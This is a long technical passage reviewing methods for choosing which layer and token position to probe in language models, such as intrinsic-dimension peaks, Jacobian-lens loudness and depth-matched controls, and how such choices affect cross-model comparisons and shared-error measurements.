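To estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the activations vary, Wang and colleagues use each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows as rᵈ, and it follows that

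P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a plane a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

Picking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension often leads to a very late one. The curve tends to have one peak in the middle layers and another, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and the second reflects the wording that the model needs for its next token. Their own rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), looks for the earlier peak:

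1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List the peaks, meaning the layers with a higher value than both neighbours.
3. Starting from the shallowest peak, look at the next w layers. Discard the peak if the values rise at every step across those layers and end above the peak.
4. Choose the first peak that survives, or the shallowest one if none does.

Here is an invented example with w = 3:

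| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 18 | 16 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 10. The three values after layer 2 (7, 9 and 12) rise at every step and end above 8, so the rule discards layer 2. The values after layer 6 (11, 10 and 13) do not rise at every step, so the rule chooses layer 6. The highest value overall is at layer 10.

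The third step is sensitive to noise in principle. If layer 4 measured 6.9 instead of 9, the values after layer 2 would no longer rise at every layer, and the rule would choose layer 2. In the experiments, however, results changed little over a wide range of w. Wang and colleagues set w to 7 for every model except the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, where they set it to 3.

### How the criteria compare

Three further criteria do use labels. For validation loss, a probe is trained at each layer, and the chosen layer is the one whose probe has the smallest prediction error on held-out examples. The other two use the gradient of that loss, which is the change to the probe's weights that would reduce the error fastest. Relative gradient norm is the gradient's size divided by the size of the weights, and the signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent the gradients are. For both, the chosen layer is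 the one with the highest value.

These are average AUROCs for probes at the last generated token, over five question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets:

| Criterion | Uses labels | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
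| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First effective peak | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Relative gradient norm | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

A bad criterion can reduce performance substantially. In Llama, choosing by signal-to-noise ratio scored 0.12 lower on questions than the two best rules, and in Mistral, choosing by effective rank scored 0.11 lower.

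The two best rules performed almost equally on questions. In Llama, the first effective peak scored 0.7253 and validation loss 0.7250, and in several cases the two rules selected the same layer. Wang and colleagues compared them in five models, using both the full response and the response cut after its first sentence. The first effective peak had the higher average in nine of the ten comparisons, but its margin ranged only from −0.004 to +0.007. The ten comparisons share the same datasets, so they are far from independent.

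On summaries, its advantage over choosing by validation loss was larger, at 0.017 in Llama and 0.060 in Mistral. Noise in the validation data, which had 800 or 1,000 examples per dataset, can't easily explain a gap of 0.060. The gap may come from using loss to choose the layer. Loss depends on how confident a probe is as well as on how it ranks the examples, so the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC. Choosing by validation AUROC would have been a fairer comparison, since AUROC is the score they report.

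The rule saves little time. Computing it for all 32 layers of Llama took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for training a probe at every layer, and both are trivial next to the time needed to generate and grade tens of thousands of answers. Researchers also still need labels to train a probe at the chosen layer. The rule would be more useful to someone who has labels for one kind of text and wants to read unlabeled text of another kind, but the experiments did not test this, because they computed the intrinsic dimension on the same datasets that supplied the labels.

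The idea that the first peak marks a layer of abstract meaning has only modest support. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes at the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on either side, for eight tasks. The chosen layer was best or tied for best in five of them. In one of those five, sorting news articles by topic, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984, so the result is little evidence that the peak is special. The rule's choice does at least depend on the network. In an image classifier whose accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, the rule chose the second-to-last layer. But the study reports no results for a probe at a fixed middle layer, which would avoid the late peak with even less computation.

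### Loudness under the Jacobian lens

A high intrinsic dimension says nothing about which judgement a layer contains. Dimofte and colleagues proposed a criterion that depends on the judgement, in their study of models that reason about which way to move on a grid. They wrote a list of words related to direction, such as "left" and "vertical", and expanded it to several hundred tokens with similar spellings or meanings. The loudness of an activation is

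loudness = log Σ P(v)

where P(v) is the probability that the Jacobian lens gives to token v, and the sum covers the whole list. If the listed tokens together have a probability of 0.6, the loudness is −0.51, and if they have 0.01, it is −4.6. The rule picks the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest positions at that layer within each chain of reasoning. To label a position, the researchers cut off the reasoning there and forced the model to name its move.

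To check the choice of layer, they also trained probes at almost every layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15, where a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.800. The best layer was 17, at 0.818, and the scores barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Layer 12, halfway through the network, scored 0.798. In Qwen3.6-35B, the loudest layer was 27, which tied for the best score with a linear probe and had the best score with a small neural network. The neural network scored 0.626 there, compared with 0.595 at layer 20, halfway through. But the researchers had fitted the lens at only nine of Qwen's layers, so the loudest layer had to be one of those nine. They conclude that choosing the loudest layer does not clearly improve on choosing the middle one.

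Loudness was much more useful for choosing positions. Probes trained and tested on loud positions outscored those trained and tested on random positions at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen. Part of this gain comes from training a separate probe for the loud positions. With a single linear probe trained on random positions in GPT-OSS-20B, changing only the reading position raised the score by 0.10, from 0.655 on random positions to 0.751 on loud ones.

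Accuracy still rose with loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed every word on the list and the two tokens on each side of it, so the trend can't be explained just by the loudest tokens being the words "left" and "right", which any probe could read. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were coordinates and arrows, written while the model traced a path. Accuracy also rose with loudness when the label was whether the goal lay to the left or right of the player, which doesn't depend on the model's answer. Loudness measured with a different list, of words about the grid's contents, did not predict how well probes could read the direction.

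Random positions are a weak baseline, however. With one position per sentence, a probe trained and tested on the loudest token scored 0.606, compared with 0.580 for one trained and tested on the closing punctuation. Someone who already uses a reasonable rule should therefore expect a gain closer to 0.03 than to 0.14.

The paper describes itself as a work in progress. It covers one kind of puzzle and two models. Its second test, on the contents of the grid, was inconclusive because probes could hardly read those contents anywhere. Fitting the lens is also slow. It took most of an estimated 90 hours of computing on one GPU, although a fitted lens can be reused for other judgements in the same model.

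### A depth-matched control

A layer rule can seem to work only because it tends to choose deeper layers. Henry (2026) found this in *Geometric Evolution Maps* by improving the control for an earlier result. The study covers 17 concepts, such as negation and formality, in 29 models, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs.

The rule is based on the observation that the difference-of-means direction for a concept changes with depth. Henry measures how well each layer separates sentences with and without the concept, then divides the network into regions at the local minima of this separation. The directions from a region's first and last layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. The rule therefore takes the direction from the region's last layer, where it should have settled, and applies it at the next layer, called the handoff layer. In the deepest region, the handoff layer is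 the region's last layer.

Henry compared layers by removing the concept's direction at each one and measuring how much of the separation was left at the end of the network. Removing it at the handoff layer left less separation than removing it at the layer with peak separation in 341 of the 493 pairs (69%). But the handoff layer is never shallower than the peak, and an edit closer to the output leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

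When Henry compared each handoff layer with a control layer of similar depth, the rule won 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%), which was not distinguishable from chance in a test across the 29 models (p = 0.456). In the first control for depth, the handoff layers had won 94.5% of 382 pairs, but that comparison was badly unbalanced. The rule's side removed directions at an average of 2.57 layers, one for each region, while the control removed a direction at a single layer, which was usually shallower. Henry withdrew the earlier claim after the balanced comparison.

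Even the better control is imperfect. The deepest region always ends at the last layer, so in 453 of the pairs at least one control layer had to come from inside a region. In the 40 pairs where this wasn't necessary, the rule beat the control in 16. The test also measures the effect of an edit instead of a probe's accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about where to read. It is still good evidence that a new rule needs a control with the same number of layers at the same depths.

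### Admitting every layer that passes

The rules so far always return a layer, even when no layer gives a trustworthy reading. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, set conditions for layers and averaged the readings from every layer that met them. They asked Gemma 4 12B to rate a whistleblower's motives and compared each rating with a probe's reading at the same token. They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written with four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. On the probes' scale, 1 is the average reading for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite.

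A layer had to meet these conditions:

- The probe has an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events it was not trained on.
- Adding an irrelevant sentence to the story, that the whistleblower acted "on a Tuesday afternoon", moves the average reading by less than 0.2 in every version of the story.
- For the probe that detects intent to harm, a sentence denying that motive gives an average reading below 0.5.

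Wu and Shi stored every third layer. Among these, layers 27 to 45 passed for self-interest and intent to harm, layers 33 to 45 passed for concern for others, and layers 15, 18 and 27 to 45 passed for duty. In the version of the model without chat training, no layer passed for self-interest or concern for others, so Wu and Shi could not report an internal reading for those motives, although a rule that always takes the best layer would still have produced one.

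Unlike a high score on the training events, the second and third conditions check the probe on the story it will be used for, where nobody knows the true reading. Wu and Shi fixed the list of layers in a pilot and registered it before the main run, so they could not adjust it to get the gap they wanted between readings and ratings. Every layer passed again in the main run, but this is weak confirmation because the main run used the same stories and changed only the invented people the model answered as. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the study does not test whether the admitted layers give better readings than a single middle layer.

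### Cost, labels and benefit

| Rule | Cost of choosing | Labels needed to choose | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, such as half or 60% | None | None | Often as good as a search, but can miss early or late signals |
| Validated sweep | One probe per layer | Yes, preferably with hard cases | Gives an honest score, but can choose a layer that relies on a shortcut |
| First effective peak | Seconds, once the activations exist | None | Equal to validation loss on questions and better on summaries, in one study |
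| Jacobian-lens loudness | Fitting a lens | None, but needs a list of words | No clear gain for layers, a substantial one for positions |
| Handoff layer | Two averages per layer | Yes | None over layers of equal depth |
| Admission conditions | One probe per layer and extra prompts | Yes | Can reject every layer, but untested against other rules |

A researcher who chooses a fixed depth before seeing any scores has no selection bias to correct and can use all the held-out data for the final test. The 60% rule from the text-classification sweeps offers these advantages only on data from outside the study it came from.

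The middle of the network is a bad guess for where to read some signals. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the best layer for detecting biased text was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, probably because particular words revealed the bias. On an easier version of the task, every layer gave nearly perfect results, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. Whether an arithmetic statement is true, by contrast, becomes readable only late in the network.

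A validated sweep is therefore the best default for anyone with labels, provided the validation data rules out the likely shortcuts. Scoring a fixed middle layer on the same test data takes little extra work and shows whether the sweep improved on it. In GPT-OSS-20B, even a perfect choice of layer would have gained only 0.02 over the halfway layer, while moving from random positions to loud ones gained about 0.14. With long chains of reasoning, searching over positions may help more than a finer search over layers.

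## Comparing models under different readout points

Suppose that a researcher wants to know which of two models represents truth more clearly. Both models read the same statements, and the researcher trains a separate probe at three relative depths in each. These are invented AUROCs:

| Relative depth | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | A, by 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 | B, by 0.01 |
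| 1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | B, by 0.06 |
| Each model's best layer | 0.88 | 0.85 | A, by 0.03 |

Model A leads model B by 0.06 at half depth but trails it by 0.06 at the final layer. If the researcher reads each model at its best layer, A leads by 0.03.

Something similar happens with real models. In the truthfulness results of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best probe on Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.037 higher than the best probe on Gemma-3-12B at 0.25 of the models' depth, but 0.008 lower at 0.44 of the depth. The 0.008 gap may be chance, so these results are better evidence that Llama's lead disappears than that it reverses. Changing the token can also change the ranking, as when Mistral-7B-Instruct led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last generated token but not at the end of the first sentence.

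### What each convention holds constant

There are four common ways to put two models on an equal footing, and each equalizes something different.

| Convention | What it holds constant | What can still differ | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | Closeness to the output | How readable the judgement still is by then | B leads by 0.06 |
| Equal relative depth | Share of the layers completed | Stage of processing | Depends on the depth |
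| Each model's validated best layer | The data and procedure for choosing | Depth, and the number of layers to choose from | A leads by 0.03, if validation finds the best layers |
| Whole depth curve | The range of depths | The rule for summarizing the curve | The lead changes hands |

The final layer suits a comparison of what the models are about to say, and using it avoids a choice of layer that could favour one of them. But researchers still have to define the final layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its readings at relative depth 1, the final layer, may not match those in its main comparisons, because the two differ by a normalization step. Papers can also count the same model's layers differently. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, count 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while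 Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, count 29, apparently because they include the starting vectors as a layer.

Reading each model at its validated best layer instead measures how well a careful researcher could read the judgement from that model. Armstrong and colleagues did this for five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tried seven depths from 0.6 to 0.9, used a fifth of the questions to pick one for each model, and tested on the rest. The chosen layers were all between 56% and 70% of the way through the model, but the search started at 0.6, so it could not have found a much earlier one.

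Validation can also select a poor readout point for one model but not for another. In Llama-3.2-1B, reading from the layer that Armstrong and colleagues chose gave the right answer to 44.7% of the test questions, but they report 53.2% for the same method at three-quarters depth. If both figures come from the same questions, the choice lowered this model's accuracy by 8.5 points, which could easily decide a comparison with another model. Nested cross-validation would make the comparison depend less on one unlucky choice of layer.

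A whole depth curve shows where the ranking changes, but it doesn't give a single winner. In the example, the averages across depths are 0.833 for A and 0.837 for B, practically a tie. Leaving out the final layer changes them to 0.86 and 0.835, which puts A ahead. Because the choice of depths can change the result this way, the researcher has to fix the range before seeing the scores.

### Why equal depth need not mean equal stage

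If model A forms its verdict at 40% of its depth and model B at 60%, reading both at the halfway point compares A's finished verdict with B's unfinished one. Relative depth is only a position in the sequence of layers, and different models may spread the same work over their layers differently.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this on short stories about family relations. Each story ended with an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the model had to complete with one word. They applied the logit lens at the last token of models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In every model, the lens began to give high probability to words for relatives about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The depth varied mainly between model families, and was earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5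 models.

The stage also depended on the question. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers appeared in the lens several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Two models could therefore be at the same stage at half depth on easy questions but at different stages on hard ones. Because these are logit-lens readings, some of the differences may reflect when a model changes coordinates rather than when it computes the answer.

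Comparing models at the final layer can also mislead. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer for up to 50% of the longest stories at intermediate layers but for only 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suggest that later training taught the model to expect a different prompt format. Someone who looked only at the final layer would count these cases as failures to work out the relation.

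Relative depth is still a reasonable first guess for matching layers across models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar last-token activations. They measured how much these lists overlapped between layers of different models. In every pair of models, the lists overlapped most between layers at roughly proportional depths.

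The match is only approximate. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, though their relative depths are 0.31 and 0.48. Wolfram and Schein also compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers corresponded almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in the smaller one. If layer 15 of the larger model matches layer 15 of the smaller one, their relative depths are 0.19 and 0.47.

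### Layers that match a band of layers

A layer in one model may have no single counterpart in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict one model's activations from another's on the same prompt. To predict layer ℓ of the target model, it first mixes the source model's layers:

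mixed activation = Σ α(ℓ, j) · h_j

Here h_j is the source model's last-token activation at layer j, and the weights α add up to 1. A second step, the same for every layer, maps the mixture into the target model's coordinates. A researcher can see from the weights which layers correspond. Pairing layers by relative depth is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the weight was spread over a band of layers around the one at the same relative depth. When the two models had different numbers of layers, the correspondence also departed from equal relative depth in the middle of the network.

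They then checked how often a predicted activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activations for other prompts. The table compares the learned map with a version of the same method that pairs layers by relative depth. It also gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions when a probe trained on the target model is applied to translated activations.

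| Pair of models | Retrieval, relative depth | Retrieval, learned map | Probe, relative depth | Probe, learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The learned map's advantage over relative depth, the best of the other methods overall, was largest when the two models came from different families. For the probe, the gain was only 0.004 to 0.037, so matching layers better helped much less with reading correctness than with reconstructing activations.

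The results suggest that comparing two single layers is arbitrary, and that averaging over a band of layers would make the comparison less arbitrary. They do not prove that stages of processing are spread over several layers. A mixture of layers contains more information than any one of them, so it could do better even if every layer had an exact counterpart. Sudakov and colleagues found that the learned maps did much worse when each was cut down to the layer with the most weight, but they had trained the maps to use many layers.

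### Five architectures at matched depth

Gabriel and colleagues compared four transformers and Mamba, a model without attention, all with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each of 160 short texts and calculated the distance between every pair of texts. They then computed the rank correlation of these distances for each pair of models. The average correlation over the ten pairs was 0.64 at the final layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. A second set of texts gave 0.65 at the final layer.

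This seems to favour the final layer as a common point of comparison, but the result may depend partly on how layers were matched. Gabriel and colleagues compared layers only at equal relative depth, which would lower the correlation if the models reached the same stage of processing at different depths. Wolfram and Schein instead matched each layer to the most similar layer in the other model, and found middle layers as similar as early and late ones. The studies also used different models, measures and ways of pooling tokens, so the matching rule may not fully explain their different results.

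The other reason is that two models can hold the same information without arranging texts at the same distances. Gabriel and colleagues tested two ways of translating activations between models. One allowed only rotations and reflections within each model's main directions, which preserve distances there, and the other allowed any linear map. They measured how often a text's translated activations were closest to the other model's activations for the same text, where guessing gives 0.03. In the middle of the network, rotations scored 0.26 to 0.40 and linear maps scored 0.56 to 0.67. At the final layer, rotations scored 0.91 and linear maps 0.82.

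The two models' middle layers therefore have more in common than a comparison of distances shows. If a researcher trains a separate probe on each model, the models don't need to share coordinates or distances, so low agreement in the middle layers isn't a reason to avoid comparing probes there.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Unlike these studies of similarity, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares verdicts directly. It does so because developers often use one model to check another, and the check misses an error if both models accept the same false claim. The paper calls this false agreement and measures it as the share of false claims that both models accept.

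The comparison covered 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: simple factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. Two models had no film-review data, leaving 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

After each claim, Gorbett and colleagues added "Is this claim true?" followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. They read the final layer's activations at that last word and trained two probes per model, one by difference of means and one by logistic regression. For the stated verdict, they used the model's probability of "Yes", which required no training.

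Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. An error on a false claim is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.28, this gives

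FA = 0.005 + 0.28 × √(0.09 × 0.0475) = 0.023

False agreement is therefore about 2.3%. It would be 0.5% if the errors were independent, and the maximum is 5%, because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Halving the correlation would lower false agreement to 1.4%. Halving both error rates would lower it further, to 1.1%, because that shrinks both terms.

At the ordinary cutoff, the stated verdicts had a false agreement of 30.2%, but many models said "Yes" far too readily. Gorbett and colleagues therefore moved each model's cutoff until its output accepted as many claims as its probe did. These are percentages of false claims:

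| Reading | Overlap if independent | Extra from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched to difference of means | 9.3 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Difference-of-means probes | 5.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Outputs, matched to logistic regression | 10.5 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Logistic probes | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first term, so the probes share fewer errors because they make fewer. Their errors are no more independent than the outputs' errors. The average correlation was 0.25 for the outputs and 0.28 for the difference-of-means probes, a difference that could be chance. For the logistic probes, the correlation was clearly higher than for the matching outputs, by 0.12. Some of that gap comes from training both probes in a pair on the same examples, since training them on separate halves lowered the correlation by 0.043.

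Unlike the outputs, the probes were trained on labels, so their lower error rate doesn't show that the models' internal verdicts are better than their stated ones. The gain also varied by dataset. With difference-of-means probes, false agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on common misconceptions, hardly changed on simple facts, and rose slightly on questions about a passage.

Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. With difference-of-means probes, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On simple facts, the pair with the least correlated errors had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the models in the first pair were less accurate.

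Reading activations can also make shared errors harder to find without labels. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. This check caught 71% to 98% of the false agreement between outputs at their ordinary cutoff, depending on the dataset, but only 5% to 39% of the false agreement between probes on the three datasets with longer texts. Part of the difference came from the outputs' bias toward "Yes", and matching the cutoffs lowered the share caught for outputs to 30% to 78%. The probes had also trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers even when they are wrong.

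### A null result for depth

All the results above come from the final layer. Gorbett and colleagues repeated some of the measurements at 50% and 75% depth in the nine models for which they had stored earlier layers, which gave 36 pairs.

Most of this check concerns a second task, finding the shared errors among the claims that both probes accept. The researchers ranked these claims in three ways: with a classifier trained on the same dataset, with one trained on the other datasets, and by how close the probes' scores were to the cutoff. They did this for two types of probe at two earlier depths, which gave twelve comparisons with the final layer.

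Only one of the twelve 95% intervals excluded zero. In that comparison, which used difference-of-means probes, the classifier trained on the same dataset gained 0.024 AUROC at half depth (interval 0.002 to 0.049). Twelve independent comparisons would produce at least one such result 46% of the time even if depth had no effect. False agreement was 9.9% at the final layer and 10.1% at three-quarters depth, and the interval for the difference was −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

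This is good evidence that, for these models and this prompt, reading at three-quarters depth instead of the final layer hardly changes the average amount of shared error. The prompt probably matters, because its last token states an answer for the model to assess. The same was true in Maiya and colleagues' experiments, where the last layer also did as well as the middle ones. The result may not hold for readings taken at the end of a bare statement.

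The check also doesn't show whether depth changes the ranking of models, because false agreement could rise for some pairs and fall for others while the average stayed near 10%. An average can also hide exceptions such as Nemotron3-49B, whose last-token signal of being tested fell to near chance after the earliest layers. The other six models, which include some of the largest, had no stored earlier layers. Nobody tested depths below one-half, where truth probes can rank negated statements backwards.

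Pooling made a bigger difference than depth in the same study. Every token before the final "Yes" or "No" is identical in the two versions of a prompt, so its activations are identical too. If a researcher averages each version over its L tokens and subtracts, everything but the last token cancels:

average(Yes) − average(No) = (h_Yes − h_No) / L

Averaging therefore only divides the last-token difference by the number of tokens in the prompt. The median prompt had under 20 tokens for simple facts and about 195 for film reviews, so averaging shrinks the signal about ten times as much for reviews. Switching from averages to the last token lowered false agreement from 11.0% to 9.1% with difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic probes. Gorbett and colleagues report that the study's conclusions were the same with both methods.

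### When a shift changes the ranking

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how closely the distances between vowels in speech models' activations matched the known acoustic distances. They separate the effect of any choice in the analysis into a common effect, which is the average shift in the scores, and a differential effect, which is how much the shift varies between systems and is missing from the average.

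In the opening example, moving from half depth to the final layer changes A's score by −0.10 and B's by +0.02, so the common effect, the average of the two changes, is −0.04. If both scores had fallen by 0.04, A would have kept its lead of 0.06. But A falls by 0.12 relative to B, more than its original lead, so the ranking reverses. The depth check on false agreement estimates a common effect, which can be near zero even when the differential effect is large.

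Khaous and Wisniewski also show that reading every system at its best layer can favour systems with more layers. Their trained speech models had 13 or 25 layers, while simple acoustic features had one and so gained nothing from selection bias. They estimate that this bias accounts for 46% of the typical margin between trained models and simple features. The inflated margin is the clearer finding, because they report both that none of 32 paired comparisons held at equal depth and that no simple baseline competed with a trained speech model under either method.

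The ranking did reverse in a test on images of simple shapes. The scores again measure how well distances in each system match the known distances. The middle column gives each model's score at a layer chosen without using the condition being scored.

| System | Best layer | Layer chosen on other conditions | Equal relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.561 | 0.466 |
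| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.448 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

ResNet-50 beats raw pixels only when the researcher picks its layer using the same scores that the comparison reports. The middle column helps explain why the trained models do worse at equal depth. CLIP loses 0.088 when its layer must be chosen to work on new conditions, and a further 0.095 when that layer must also be at the same depth as the other models' layers. Comparing models at equal depth therefore removes the selection bias, but it can force a model to use an unsuitable layer.

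The three trained models rank in the same order in every column, so these results do not show that the choice of layer reverses rankings among deep networks. Selection bias should also matter less in a comparison of two language models, because it barely grows from 32 to 80 layers when the layers' errors are highly correlated.

This problem is worse in searches for matching layers, because the number of comparisons is the product of the two models' layer counts. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the highest similarity among unrelated layers tends to rise with the number of pairs. They correct for this by shuffling which text goes with which activation in one model, repeating the whole search, and recording the highest similarity produced by chance.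 After this correction and one for the width of the activations, much of the earlier evidence that larger models become more alike disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction and applies one shuffle to all of a model's layers, which keeps the layers correlated with one another.

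A researcher could do the same with verdict probes by shuffling the labels and repeating the search over layers. That would show how high the best score can be when the activations contain no information about the label. It would not correct the gap between two models that both contain real information about the label. A score on held-out data is better for that.

### The same questions with different labels

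Even with identical readout points, a comparison can be unfair if the labels depend on the model. When each model answers questions itself, each has its own set of right and wrong answers, and some sets are easier to predict than others. The study of false agreement did not have this problem because every model judged the same claims, so the right answers were the same for all of them.

Gabriel and colleagues came across this when they tried to predict from Pythia's activations which questions it would answer correctly. The nearest question in activation space had the same label, right or wrong, 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Pythia had answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly and none of 24 arithmetic questions. A detector that only recognized arithmetic would have an AUROC of 0.94 on these labels. The same detector would score 0.5 for a model that was equally good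 at both kinds of question.

A correctness probe could therefore rank Pythia above the other model simply because Pythia's mistakes are concentrated in one subject. When Gabriel and colleagues looked at the factual questions alone, the nearest question shared a label 83% of the time, against 77% by chance, which was not a significant difference. Only three of those 24 questions had wrong answers, so the test could easily have missed a real signal. A fair comparison of correctness probes needs enough right and wrong answers from every model on each kind of question, and should score each kind separately.
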